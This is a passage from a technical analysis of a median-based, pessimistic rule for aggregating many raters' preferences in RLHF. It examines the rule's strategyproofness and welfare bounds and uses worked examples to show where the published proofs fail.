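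The meaning of 0 also depends on how the developer measures the feature. If a feature ranges from l to u and the vote is undecided, the rule sets the feature to the point in that range closest to zero. Suppose caution ranges from 0 to 1 and the plausible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5. The rule then sets caution to 0, its lowest level. If the developer had instead measured boldness, defined as 1 minus caution, the raters' answers would be the same, but the plausible medians would run from −0.5 to 0.1, and the rule would set boldness to 0, the highest level of caution.

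Zhu and colleagues make this choice explicit by subtracting a reference vector from all the features. They suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. The median rule as published has no reference vector, but a developer could add one, such as the model's feature average before training. The averages of undecided features would then stay at their pre-training values. The developer has to choose the reference before collecting answers, since otherwise raters could influence it.

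### Whether pessimism helps in a box

The examples that justify pessimism involve a choice among separate options, where an overrated option can be chosen over a good one. This can't happen in a box, where the developer decides each feature separately. When every feature ranges from −1 to 1, pessimism can do worse than following the estimates.

Suppose a single rater's true weight on a feature is 0.2 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. A developer who follows the sign of the estimate is wrong 16% of the time and loses 0.4 each time, for an average loss of 0.06. A pessimistic developer who uses an interval of plus or minus two standard errors sets the feature to 0 about 84% of the time and loses 0.2 each time, for an average loss of 0.17. Following the sign has the lower expected loss for any true weight, provided that the estimation errors are symmetric and small errors are more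 common than large ones. This is because even an uncertain estimate is more likely to have the right sign than the wrong one, while choosing 0 always gives up half of the possible gain.

A similar problem arises if the developer judges the worst case by regret, the shortfall from the best policy. In the example with three intervals, if the true median weight is −0.1, setting caution to +1 falls 0.2 short of the best achievable value. If the true median weight is 0.5, setting caution to 0 falls 0.5 short. The pessimistic rule maximises the lowest value a policy could have rather than minimising regret.

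This is consistent with the bounds proved by Jin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, which are small when the data cover the best policy well. In a box centred on zero, however, the best policy takes every feature with a nonzero weight to one end of its range, including features the raters rarely compared. Pessimism has a clear advantage when the best policy stays at zero on the poorly covered features. That can happen if the features range from 0 to 1, because zero is then a good choice for any feature the raters dislike. Pessimism therefore relies on the default being sensible, which is more plausible if the default is a model that already works reasonably well.

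### Confidence sets that are not boxes

The published rule uses ellipsoids as its confidence sets, which link a rater's weights on different features. If the weight on directness is at its lowest plausible value, the weight on caution can't also be at its lowest.

The link can change the policy. Suppose three raters judge two features, with estimates of (3, 3), (1, 0.3) and (−3, −3), and each confidence set is a disc of radius 0.5. Rater 2 is in the middle on both features, whichever vectors we pick from the discs, so the plausible medians are exactly rater 2's disc. A policy's score is then

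z₁ + 0.3z₂ − 0.5√(z₁² + z₂²).

With both features limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best choice is (1, 0.75), which scores 0.6. If the confidence sets were squares of the same width, rater 2's intervals would be [0.5, 1.5] and [−0.2, 0.8], and the best choice would be (1, 0). With discs, raising the second feature adds little uncertainty because the policy is already subject to uncertainty about the first.

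The result also depends on which rater supplies each median. Suppose the estimates are instead (1, 3), (3, 0.3) and (−3, −3). Their median is still (1, 0.3), but rater 1 supplies the median on the first feature and rater 2 the median on the second. Their errors are unrelated, so both medians can be at their lowest at once. The plausible medians fill a square and the rule chooses (1, 0), although all the confidence sets are still discs. The rule is therefore no longer a separate vote on each feature, because the raters' answers about the first feature can affect its choice on the second. This affects how much they can gain by lying.

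### Computing the policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't give a procedure for finding the policy with the highest score. Half of this task is easy, because a policy's score is the minimum of many linear functions of z and is therefore concave. Any local maximum is also a global maximum, so standard methods can maximise the score over a box if they can compute it for any given policy.

Computing that score is the hard part, because the median is neither a convex nor a concave function of the raters' vectors. One method that always works is to consider, for each feature, every smallest possible majority of the raters, since the median is low if any such majority has low weights. Once the developer has fixed a majority for each feature, finding the worst vectors is a convex problem that ordinary software can solve. But with three raters and ten features, this method requires solving 3¹⁰,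 or 59,049, convex problems for every policy the developer scores. With eleven raters, the number is 462¹⁰, about 4 × 10²⁶. A cleverer search might need far fewer.

The simplest solution is to replace each ellipsoid with a box around it and use the closed form, which only requires sorting. The box for rater i extends f·√((Σ_i⁻¹)_jj) to either side of the estimate for feature j. Because the boxes contain the ellipsoids, the result is still a valid lower bound on the policy's value, but it is more pessimistic. With a single rater and d equally covered features, the penalty on a policy at a corner of the box is √d times larger than with the ellipsoid, or ten times larger for a hundred features.

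Building the intervals directly avoids much of this loss. With 11 raters, 100 features and δ = 0.05, each weight's interval has to extend about 4.1 standard errors to either side for all 1,100 intervals to contain the true weights with 95% probability. A box around the corresponding ellipsoid extends 11.9 standard errors. Both figures assume that the estimates are approximately normal. If the developer uses the fitted probabilities to compute the standard errors, the standard errors depend on the raters' answers, so raters could influence the width of their own intervals, which the published rule doesn't allow.

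Neither method applies directly to a large language model, because its policy is a neural network and the developer can't set z freely. Zhu and colleagues mention approximations such as keeping the trained model close to the original. Pessimistic versions of neural reward models also exist.

### Tasks with several steps

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the rule to tasks in which the system acts several times, such as booking a trip over a series of messages. Raters compare two complete sequences of H steps that start from the same situation, and the probability that they prefer one depends on the difference between the two sequences' total rewards. The only change to the fitting step is that x_j becomes the difference between the summed features of the two sequences.

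A policy now influences which situations it will face, so averaging features over a fixed set of prompts no longer works. The rule uses the policy's state visitation instead, which is the proportion of steps that the policy spends in each situation. Averaging the features over these situations gives a new z, and the policy's total value to a rater is H⟨θ, z⟩. The set of plausible medians, the worst-case score and the maximisation are the same as before. (The published version leaves out the factor H, which doesn't change the choice of policy. It also omits the division by n from Σ_i, without which the confidence sets would shrink too fast.)

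Comparisons of longer sequences may be less informative, because differences in total reward can grow with H and one-sided answers carry little information. HLB replaces LB in the factor 1/γ, so five steps at LB = 1 enlarge the radius as much as one step at LB = 5.

The extension also needs two conditions. First, the developer must know how the system's actions lead from one situation to the next, so that they can compute how often a policy that nobody has run would visit each situation. Jin and colleagues handle unknown transitions by subtracting a penalty at every step, working backwards from the last, but they assume that the data include a numerical reward for each step. Second, the feature averages over visited situations must form a box. This is harder to satisfy than with a single response, because an early action can rule out later ones. For example, an assistant that books the first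 flight it finds scores high on speed, but it can no longer ask which airport the traveller prefers.

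## How much a rater can still gain by lying

No lie helps a rater under the coordinate-wise median when the developer knows the reward vectors exactly, the number of raters is odd and the policies form a box. This protection weakens when the developer has to estimate the reward vectors. An honest rater's mild preference may then have a confidence interval that includes zero, in which case the pessimistic rule counts that rater as undecided. The rater can get a full vote by overstating the preference.

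### An exaggeration that pays

In the earlier example, three raters' intervals for the weight on caution left the vote undecided, and the rule set that weight to 0. Rater 2's true weight is 0.2, and honest answers give the interval [−0.1, 0.5]. If rater 2 instead answers as a person with a weight of 0.6 would, the interval keeps its width and moves up to [0.3, 0.9].

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
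|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rater 2, exaggerating | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rater 3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The plausible medians are now all above zero, so the rule sets caution to +1 and rater 2's true utility rises from 0 to 0.2. The lie is mild. Given two responses that differ by one unit of caution, rater 2 picks the more cautious one 65% of the time instead of 55%.

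Rater 2 still gains 0.17 on average by exaggerating when we account for variation between batches of answers. This assumes that the other two raters' intervals stay as they are and that rater 2's half-width of 0.3 is three standard errors, so rater 2's estimate varies by about 0.1 from batch to batch. The rule then sets caution to +1 in about 16% of batches if rater 2 is honest and in more than 99% if rater 2 exaggerates.

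When every confidence set is a box, a rater never loses by overstating a weight in its true direction, because moving an interval up can only move the median up. Rater 2 therefore doesn't need to know the other raters' answers. Pretending to have the opposite preference can only hurt the rater.

### The published bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the gain in their Theorem 4.1. For every rater i, and whatever the other raters answer, they bound the gain from lying by

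C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/n), with κ_i = max over all policies of √(zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z).

Here C is a constant that includes the factor 1/γ. The quantity κ_i is the largest coverage number that any policy has under rater i's comparisons, so it measures uniform coverage. The rater can't change it, because it depends only on the pairs the developer chose beforehand.

Suppose there are ten features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and that each comparison tests one feature, with a difference of one unit. The developer divides the comparisons equally among the features. Then Σ_i is the identity matrix divided by 10, and κ_i is √(10 × 10) = 10. If we set C to 1 and ignore the logarithm, the bound is 10√(10/n). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100,000 labels from each rater. A rater gains 0.1 when a feature with a weight of 0.1 moves from neutral to the end the rater prefers.

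With 11 raters and δ = 0.05, the logarithm raises the required number of labels per rater to about 154,000. The factor 1/γ raises it much further. If reward vectors have length at most 1 and feature vectors have length at most √10, 1/γ as printed is about 26, which brings the requirement to about 100 million.

With this way of choosing pairs, the number of labels needed grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features to 20 requires eight times as many labels. The developer needs fewer labels if the pairs differ by one unit in all ten features, in varied combinations of directions. Σ_i is then the identity matrix, κ_i falls to about 3.2, and 10,000 labels are enough, ignoring constant factors. Such pairs may be hard to find, and one-sided answers to pairs that differ a lot would cancel part of the benefit.

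For tasks with several steps, Kleine Buening and colleagues state a bound of the same form. It leaves out the number of steps, H, so the gain in total utility can be H times as large.

### The three cases of the proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues build the proof in three cases that differ in what the developer knows.

In the first case, the developer knows every rater's vector exactly, and the rule is the noiseless median rule, under which no lie helps.

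In the second case, the developer knows rater i's vector exactly but has only confidence sets for the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy, because the rule decides each feature separately. If rater i likes a feature, overstating its weight changes nothing, and reporting a dislike can only move the outcome against the rater's preference.

In the third case, the developer has only a confidence set for rater i as well. Let π° be the policy that the rule would choose if it knew θ_i exactly. By the second case, no lie can get rater i a better policy than π°, so the gain from lying is at most what an honest rater loses because the developer has to estimate θ_i. The proof bounds this loss in three steps:

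1. The true utility of π° exceeds its worst utility over rater i's confidence set by at most 2f times the coverage number of π°, because every vector in the set is within 2f of the true one.
2. The policy chosen from the honest answers has at least as high a worst utility over that set as π° does.
3. The true utility of the chosen policy is at least its worst utility, provided the set contains θ_i.

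Adding the steps gives a loss of at most 2f times the coverage number of π°. That policy depends on the other raters' answers, which could be anything, so the proof replaces its coverage number with the largest one, κ_i.

### Why every policy needs coverage

A welfare guarantee based on pessimism needs good coverage only of the best policy. Limiting what a rater can gain by lying takes broader coverage, because the other raters determine where that rater's vote matters. Suppose a developer showed rater i few pairs that differed in caution, so that rater i's weight on caution is poorly estimated. If most of the others clearly want less caution, the poor estimate has no effect. If the others split evenly, rater i's vote decides, and the wide interval around that weight lets rater i gain a lot by exaggerating. Strategyproofness has to hold in both cases, so the developer needs good coverage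 of caution even if the best policy has none.

The earlier rater had 200 comparisons, 160 on directness and 40 on caution. If both features range from 0 to 1, a policy that is fully direct with no caution has a coverage number of 1.12, while a policy with the maximum of both has 2.5, which is κ_i. If the first policy is the best one, requiring uniform coverage more than doubles the bound, so reaching the same bound takes five times as many labels. If the features instead lie in a box centred on zero and each comparison tests a single feature, all corners have the same coverage number, so requiring uniform coverage doesn't increase the bound when the best policy is a corner.

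Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which assumes that all other raters answer honestly. It makes honesty an approximate equilibrium instead of the best strategy against every possible set of answers. They remark that it needs coverage only of the policy the rule chooses when all raters are honest.

The caution example contradicts this remark. All three raters are honest at first, and the rule sets caution to 0. That policy's feature average is zero, so its coverage number is also zero and the bound allows no gain, yet rater 2 gains 0.2 by exaggerating. The proof depends instead on π°, which sets caution to +1 here. Its coverage number limits the gain to 0.6, twice the half-width of 0.3, which is consistent with rater 2's gain.

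### Where the proof fails

The argument in the second case assumes that a rater's report on one feature can't affect the decision on another. This is true if the confidence sets are boxes, but the published rule uses ellipsoids.

The earlier example has estimates of (1, 3), (3, 0.3) and (−3, −3) and discs of radius 0.5. Rater 1 supplies the median on the first feature, rater 2 supplies the median on the second, and the rule picks the policy (1, 0). If rater 1's true vector is (1, 3) but she answers according to (5, 3), rater 2 supplies both medians, the set of plausible medians is rater 2's disc, and the rule picks (1, 0.75).

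| | Rater 1 honest | Rater 1 answers by (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible medians | Square from (0.5, −0.2) to (1.5, 0.8) | Disc of radius 0.5 around (3, 0.3) |
| Chosen policy | (1, 0) | (1, 0.75) |
| Rater 1's true utility | 1 | 3.25 |

She lies only about the first feature, which the rule already sets as she wants, and gains 2.25 on the second feature. The policies and her gain are the same if the developer knows rater 1's vector exactly, so the claim in the second case is false for ellipsoids.

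More labels do not remove this gain. Suppose the discs have radius r and rater 2's estimate is (3, 0.6r). However small r is, the rule picks (1, 0) if rater 1 is honest and (1, 0.75) if she lies, so she still gains 2.25. But the theorem's bound shrinks to zero with r. All three raters have even coverage, so no assumption about coverage alone can make the theorem true.

This kind of lie is less worrying in practice than in theory. As r shrinks, the lie works only if rater 2's weight on the second feature is closer and closer to zero, which becomes less likely with real raters. The lie can also backfire. If rater 1's true vector is (1, −3) and rater 3's estimate is (−3, 3), the same exaggeration about the first feature again moves the policy from (1, 0) to (1, 0.75), and rater 1 loses 2.25. She would therefore have to know roughly how the others answered, although strategyproofness is supposed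 to hold whatever they answer.

The second step of the third case has a gap. It treats the chosen policy as maximising rater i's worst utility, but the policy maximises the value under the worst median. Suppose rater i's confidence set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (0.4, 1), and the developer knows that the other two raters have the vectors (−1, 2) and (1, 2). Rater i's weight on the first feature is the median and may be negative, so the rule picks (0, 1), whereas π° is (1, 1). The worst utility over rater i's disc is 0.5 for the chosen policy and 0.69 for π°, the reverse of what the step requires. The final bound still holds in this example, because rater i loses 0.4 and the bound is 1.41.

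The theorem also attaches a probability of 1 − δ to a difference between two expected utilities. Once the other raters' answers are fixed, this difference is a fixed number, so the probability has nothing to refer to. The proof only covers cases where rater i's confidence set contains θ_i. In other cases, an honest rater could lose up to 2BL, so a bound on the expected gain needs an extra term of 2δBL. With δ = 0.05 and BL = √10, this term is 0.32, three times the target of 0.1 in the ten-feature example. The developer can make the term negligible by setting δ to 1/n, which increases the number of labels needed in that example from 154,000 to about 250,000 before constants.

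These steps come from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still describe the rule as approximately strategyproof under coverage assumptions. The example with the discs concerns the rule itself, so a better proof can't remove it. Only a different rule or a further condition could.

### A bound that holds for boxes

The developer can repair the guarantee by giving each weight its own interval, so that every confidence set is a box. The bound below does not appear in Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the voting form of the rule. Assume that the number of raters is odd and each feature ranges from −1 to 1. Let w_j be the half-width of the interval for rater i's weight on feature j, and suppose that all of rater i's honest intervals contain the true weights. Then no lie can gain rater i more than

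2(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d).

Each feature gets a separate vote, so it is enough to show that the gain on feature j is at most 2w_j. Suppose the true weight θ_ij is positive. The argument for a negative weight is the same with the signs reversed, and a rater with a weight of zero has nothing to gain.

- If the honest interval lies entirely above zero, rater i already votes for more of the feature, and no other answer could help more.
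- If the interval includes zero, rater i abstains. The interval has a length of 2w_j and contains both zero and θ_ij, so θ_ij is at most 2w_j.
  - If the rule sets the feature to −1, more than half of the raters have voted for less of it. Rater i is not one of them, so a lie can't change the outcome.
  - If the rule sets the feature to 0, a lie can raise it to +1 at most, which is worth θ_ij and therefore no more than 2w_j.
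  - If the rule sets the feature to +1, rater i has nothing to gain.

The interval can't lie entirely below zero, because it contains θ_ij.

The proof doesn't use the widths of the other raters' intervals, so another rater's poor coverage gives rater i no extra opportunity to gain by lying. It also doesn't restrict how rater i lies, because it compares the honest outcome with the best outcome any interval could achieve. The bound therefore also covers a rater who answers honestly and then flips selected labels, a case the published definition leaves out.

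To turn this into a bound on the expected gain, let δ be the probability that at least one of rater i's honest intervals misses the true weight. In that event, an honest rater can lose at most twice the sum of the absolute weights. The expected gain is therefore at most

2 Σ_j w_j + 2δ Σ_j |θ_ij|.

The same inequality holds whatever the other raters answer, so the rule is ε-strategyproof with this ε under the original definition.

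If the developer draws a box around each ellipsoid, the half-width w_j is f·√((Σ_i⁻¹)_jj), and the half-widths sum to at most √d·κ_i·f. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average of zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z over the corners of the box equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ_i⁻¹, so κ_i² is at least that sum. Uniform coverage therefore still bounds the gain, but the bound is larger by a factor of √d. In the ten-feature example, ignoring constants, the box version needs 4 million labels instead of 100,000.

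The developer can also calculate the numbers for the box version, which has no unknown constant. With 11 raters and ten features, all 110 intervals contain the true weights with 95% probability if each has a half-width of about 3.5 standard errors. If a rater makes m comparisons in which only one feature differs, by one unit, the standard error of that feature's estimated weight is at best 2/√m. With 1,000 labels per rater, or 100 per feature, the standard error is at best 0.2 and the half-width 0.7. Guaranteeing that the total gain from lying is at most 0.1 would take about 20 million labels per rater.

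That figure assumes a rater whose weights on all ten features give about the strongest possible incentive to lie. A rater whose weight on a feature is larger than 2w_j in absolute value can't gain by lying about it, as long as the interval contains the true weight. If every weight is at least 0.5 in absolute value, about 800 labels per feature (8,000 in total) remove the incentive. Raters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate only on features whose weights are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates.

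### The median protects against lying, and pessimism weakens it

If a developer dropped the confidence sets and took the median of the estimates, a rater could still gain by exaggerating, because an honest estimate sometimes has the wrong sign. Suppose the other raters split evenly on a feature, so that rater i decides it. If the true weight is θ_ij and the honest estimate has the wrong sign with probability p, rater i does worse by 2p|θ_ij| on average with an honest report than with one so extreme that its estimate always has the right sign.

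If errors are normally distributed, this loss is at most 0.34 standard errors, which occurs when the weight is about 0.75 standard errors. The sign is almost never wrong for a strong preference, and a weak preference isn't worth lying about. A rater who doesn't know how the others will vote gains even less, because one vote changes the outcome only when the others split evenly. With 101 raters who are equally likely to be on either side, that happens only 8% of the time.

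Pessimism lets raters gain more by exaggerating. With intervals that extend 3.5 standard errors to either side, an honest rater whose weight is 2.7 standard errors abstains about 79% of the time. If the rater's vote is decisive, exaggerating it gains about 2.1 standard errors on average, about six times the maximum gain under the plain median.

Rater 2's true weight on caution is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1, so the estimate is negative only 2% of the time. Under the plain median, rater 2 therefore gains about 0.009 by exaggerating, compared with 0.17 under the pessimistic rule. An honest rater counts as undecided more often when the intervals are wider.

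The median is what limits a liar's gain, so any case for pessimism has to rest on welfare. A developer who keeps the confidence sets also has to expect raters to exaggerate. The raters' fitted vectors would then still indicate which features they like and dislike, but not how strongly. The effect on average welfare is a separate question.

### Limiting a group's influence instead of its gain

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a different kind of limit on manipulation. They consider a fixed list of possible responses and assume that each rater ranks all of them. A group consists of everyone who has the same favourite response, and w is the group's share of all raters. Their condition, called population-bounded manipulability, requires that however the members of one group misreport their rankings, the policy chooses the group's favourite with a probability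 of at most

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 1/2, a group with 10% of the raters cannot raise the probability of its favourite above 55%. If γ₁ is 1, the limit is 10%. Under any version of the condition, only a group that includes all the raters can make its favourite certain.

Kim and colleagues prove that standard RLHF with pooled comparisons violates the condition for every choice of γ₁ and γ₂. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Random dictatorship, which chooses each response with a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first, satisfies the strictest version of the condition. But these shares can't be determined from pooled comparisons, because populations with different favourites can produce the same results. Kim and colleagues' rule finds the shares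 compatible with the comparisons and chooses a policy close to them.

This limit covers lies coordinated by a whole group, which Theorem 4.1 doesn't, and it needs neither features nor a box. But it doesn't bound the gain from lying. If a 10% group's favourite response had a probability of 5% under honest reports, the condition with γ₁ = 1/2 would allow the group to raise it to 55%. More labels don't tighten the limit. Kim and colleagues note that the condition doesn't constrain an individual's incentive to misreport. The condition also concerns only the probability of a group's favourite response, so a group can influence the choice among its less preferred responses without violating it.

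The median rule fails their condition. If 51% of the raters clearly want more of a feature, the rule sets it to the top of its range with certainty, even if they all report honestly. The condition requires a probability below 1 for any group smaller than the whole population.

A developer with separate records for each rater could use random dictatorship, drawing one rater at random and choosing the best policy for that rater's fitted vector. The answers of raters who aren't drawn have no effect, so the only reason to lie is to make one's own vector easier to estimate, as under the plain median. But the rule ignores compromises. In the first section's example, where output B gives everybody 1/2, random dictatorship would choose A or C and never B.

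## Welfare lost, and how many raters and labels the rule needs

The median limits what one liar can gain, but average welfare depends on the mean of the raters' reward vectors, not on their median. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the resulting welfare gap in their Theorem 4.2. Suppose all raters answer honestly, and let z* be the feature average of the policy with the highest average welfare. With probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare gap of the rule's policy is at most

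C √(d·log(k/δ)/k) + C·k·κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ* is the largest coverage number that z* has under any rater's comparisons, and C stands for constants, including the factor 1/γ. The rater term, which is the part with √(d/k), shrinks only as the developer recruits more raters. The label term, which is the rest, shrinks as each rater answers more comparisons. The bound requires coverage of only the best policy, not uniform coverage. It has the same form for tasks with several steps.

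In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the rule converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and samples increase. The bound supports this only if n grows faster than k², because the label term contains a factor of k. In the earlier example, there are ten features that range from −1 to 1, Σ_i is the identity matrix divided by 10, and κ* is 10. If each rater gives a million answers, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is smallest with about 14 raters, and each additional rater weakens the guarantee.

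### Where the two terms come from

Let μ be the mean of the true reward vectors, m their coordinate-wise median, and ẑ the feature average of the policy the rule picks. The welfare gap is ⟨μ, z*⟩ − ⟨μ, ẑ⟩. Suppose every confidence set contains its rater's true vector. Then m is one of the plausible medians.

Replacing the mean μ with the median m changes the gap by ⟨μ − m, z* − ẑ⟩, which is small if the two are close. The rater term comes from this change. A lemma in the paper shows that the distance between the median and the mean is at most on the order of σ√(d·log(1/δ)/k), where σ measures the spread of the raters' weights.

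What remains is ⟨m, z*⟩ − ⟨m, ẑ⟩, the loss measured by the true median. By the same three inequalities as for a single rater, this is at most the amount by which the pessimistic score of z* falls short of ⟨m, z*⟩. That shortfall comes from the error in the plausible medians, and it produces the label term. (The published proof also compares the two policies under a set of plausible averages, but the two quantities that this adds cancel each other exactly.)

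In a box centred on zero, the pessimistic rule has no worst-case advantage over taking the median of the estimates. Suppose every interval for feature j has a half-width of w_j and contains the true weight. The pessimistic rule leaves the feature at 0 only if the true median is within 2w_j of zero, so it loses at most 2w_j. A developer who takes the median of the estimates picks the wrong end only if the true median is within w_j of zero. The loss is then twice the size of the true median, which is also at most 2w_j.

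### When the median and the mean disagree

The lemma behind the rater term is false as stated. It assumes only that the raters' vectors are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Reward vectors of bounded length always satisfy this tail condition.

Suppose there is one feature, which ranges from −1 to 1. Sixty percent of raters mildly like it and have a weight of +0.1, while the other 40% have a weight of −1. The median weight is +0.1, so the rule sets the feature to +1. The mean weight is −0.34, so this gives an average welfare of −0.34, while setting the feature to −1 would give +0.34. The welfare gap is 0.68 however many raters the developer recruits and however many questions they answer.

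The proof of the lemma goes wrong when it bounds the chance that at least half the raters fall more than t above the mean. This chance is small only if each rater does so with probability below 1/2. The sub-Gaussian condition guarantees that for large t, but not for small t. In the example, a rater is 0.44 above the mean with probability 0.6, so with many raters the median is almost certain to be that far above it.

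The median of a distribution is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so on a feature that ranges from −1 to 1, the median rule loses at most two standard deviations of the raters' weights in welfare. This limit doesn't shrink as the number of raters grows.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state, in Corollary 4.6, that with enough labels the rule's welfare is at least 1 − O(√(d·log(k/δ)/k)) times the best attainable welfare. In the example, the rule's welfare is −1 times the best attainable.

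The lemma can fail even when tastes are distributed symmetrically, so that their mean and median agree. Suppose half the population has a weight of 1.1 and the other half −0.9, so the mean is 0.1. In a random sample with an odd number of raters, the median is the weight of whichever half has more raters in the sample. The rule therefore sets the feature low in about half of all samples and loses about 0.2 in welfare each time, even with a million raters.

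The lemma requires the mean and median to agree and enough people to be near the middle of the distribution. If the density of weights near the median is g, the median of k raters typically falls within about 1/(2g√k) of the population's median. In a polarised population, g is almost zero, so this error can be large.

Where both conditions hold, the rater term is larger than necessary. Suppose the weights on each feature follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer knows every rater's vector. The expected loss from using the median is then at most about 0.16/√k per feature, so 260 raters keep the total loss on ten features below 0.1. The rater term requires 1,000 raters even with its constants set to 1. Those constants include the length of z*, which is √10 here and raises the requirement to 10,000.

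Skewed tastes seem likely in practice. Most people may slightly enjoy a flippant tone that a minority finds hurtful.

More labels can increase this loss. In the 60/40 example, the raters with a weight of +0.1 count as undecided while their intervals include zero, so the pessimistic rule leaves the feature at 0 and loses 0.34. Once more labels narrow their intervals enough to exclude zero, these raters win the vote and the loss doubles to 0.68.

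The effect is sharper when a developer takes the median of the estimates without confidence sets. With fewer than about 370 comparisons on the feature, more than a sixth of the mild majority get a negative estimate by chance. These raters and the 40% who really dislike the feature together form a majority, so the rule picks the end that is best for average welfare. More accurate estimates reverse that choice and lower average welfare.

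### No strategyproof rule avoids the loss

Like the median, any exactly strategyproof rule must ignore how strongly raters feel about a single feature, even when the rectangle condition holds. A rater with a positive weight wants the feature as high as possible, whether the weight is 0.1 or 1. If reporting 0.1 and reporting 1 led to different average levels of the feature, a rater with one of those weights would gain by reporting the other, so a strategyproof rule must give both reports the same average level.

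In one population, 60% of raters have a weight of +0.1 and 40% have −1, as before. In a second, 60% have +1 and 40% have −0.1. We can turn the first population into the second by changing one rater at a time without reversing anybody's preference, so a strategyproof rule gives both the same level z. The mean weights are −0.34 and +0.56, so the rule loses 0.34(1 + z) of welfare in the first population and 0.56(1 − z) in the second. Whatever z is, at least one of these losses is 0.42 or more, however many raters there are.

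Approximate strategyproofness is less restrictive. Suppose the developer knows the reported weights, caps each one between −1 and 1, and sets every feature to 25 times the mean report, capped to the same range. (This rule doesn't appear in the paper.) With 5,000 raters, one rater can move the mean by at most 2/5,000 and the feature by at most 0.01. If raters answer honestly, the welfare lost on a feature whose mean weight is M is |M| − 25M² when |M| is below 0.04 and zero otherwise, so it never exceeds 0.01. Over ten features, a rater whose true weights also lie between −1 and 1 can gain at most 0.1 by lying, and the rule loses at most 0.1 in average welfare when everyone is honest. Both limits hold for every distribution of tastes, including the 60/40 one.

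Raters can still gain a little by exaggerating under this rule. If all raters in the 60/40 example report their preference as strongly as possible, the mean report is +0.2, the rule sets the feature to +1, and the loss is again 0.68. The guarantee is therefore useful only if raters won't lie for a gain of 0.01 per feature. A rule based on the median already ignores how strong preferences are, so exaggeration does it less harm.

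### Raters who exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues use that point to prove, in Proposition 4.3, that the same bound on the welfare gap holds when every rater follows a weakly dominant strategy. A strategy is weakly dominant if it serves the rater at least as well as any other, whatever the other raters do.

They argue that such a strategy may overstate a weight but never reverses its sign, so exaggeration protects the signs from estimation errors and cannot increase the welfare gap.

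This holds when the median and the mean have the same sign and each weight has its own interval. In the earlier example, five raters had positive estimates but three of them abstained, so the rule set the feature to 0. If the true weights equal those estimates, their mean is 0.27, so the rule loses 0.27 in average welfare when the raters answer honestly. If all five exaggerate, the rule sets the feature to +1 and the loss disappears. The minority side can also exaggerate, but it never gets more than half of the votes.

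The argument fails when the median and the mean have opposite signs. In the 60/40 example with wide intervals, the mild majority abstains if honest, and the welfare loss is 0.34. If the same raters exaggerate, they win the vote and the loss rises to 0.68. Exaggeration can therefore increase the welfare loss, contrary to the proof.

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim to show that a weakly dominant strategy exists, but their proof only describes what one would have to look like. When the confidence sets are ellipsoids, the best lie can depend on the other raters' answers, as the example with three discs showed. A cap on the length of the whole reward vector is another obstacle, because a rater who claims the strongest possible preference on one feature cannot claim any preference on another. A dominant strategy does exist in a simpler setting, where each comparison tests one feature and each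 weight has its own interval and its own cap. The strategy is to always pick the response with more of what the rater likes, whereas a sincere rater would occasionally pick the other one.

### The factor of k

The factor of k in the label term comes from how the proof compares two medians. The proof replaces the true vectors with other plausible vectors, one rater at a time. Each replacement moves the median on a feature by at most the change in that rater's weight, so k replacements move it by at most k times the largest change.

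But the total can't be that large. If every rater's weight on a feature changes by at most e, the median also changes by at most e. Lowering every weight by e lowers the median by e, and raising every weight by e raises it by e. The new weights all lie between these two extremes, so the new median does too. If the weights of 1,000 raters are each off by up to 0.01, the median is off by at most 0.01, while the published argument allows an error of 10.

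The last step of the welfare proof can therefore use a different bound. For any plausible median θ,

⟨m − θ, z*⟩ ≤ Σ_j |z*_j| · (largest error in any rater's weight on feature j).

With ellipsoids, the error in rater i's weight on feature j is at most 2f√((Σ_i⁻¹)_jj). The replacement bound grows with the number of raters only through the logarithm in f, so convergence no longer requires n to grow faster than k².

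The improvement is visible in the special cases in Kleine Buening and colleagues' Corollary 4.5. With one rater, their bound is of order κ*√(d/n), which matches the usual bound for pessimistic learning from comparisons. If all k raters have the same reward vector, the mean equals the median and the rater term disappears, but the factor of k remains. The guarantee for 100 identical raters is therefore 100 times weaker than for one, although together they supply 100 times as much information.

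Having k identical raters instead of one neither multiplies the rule's loss by k nor reduces it. Suppose everyone's weight on a feature is slightly below w, the half-width of the intervals. However many raters there are, the median of the lower ends stays around or below zero, so the rule usually leaves the feature at 0 and loses about w. Pooling the raters' answers would reduce the loss in proportion to 1/√k.

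Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark, citing a construction by Zhu and colleagues, that no RLHF method can guarantee a welfare gap smaller than order √(d/n). This agrees with the earlier results for one rater. They give no proof for several raters, and the true lower bound is probably smaller, around √(d/(kn)), because averaging k separate fits partly cancels their errors.

### Features that change together

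The published label term has another defect. For each replacement, it counts the full length of the change in the rater's vector, measured by Σ_i. But a replacement may move the median on only some features, and if Σ_i isn't diagonal, the part of the change on those features can be much longer by that measure than the whole change. This can't happen if Σ_i is diagonal.

Suppose 101 honest raters judge two features. 100 of them have the weights (0.5, 0.5), and the last has (−0.1, −0.1). In nearly every comparison, the two features rise or fall together by the same amount, so the answers determine the sum of a rater's two weights precisely but reveal very little about the difference. The best policy is (1, 1), and its value depends only on the sum, so its coverage number is about 1.

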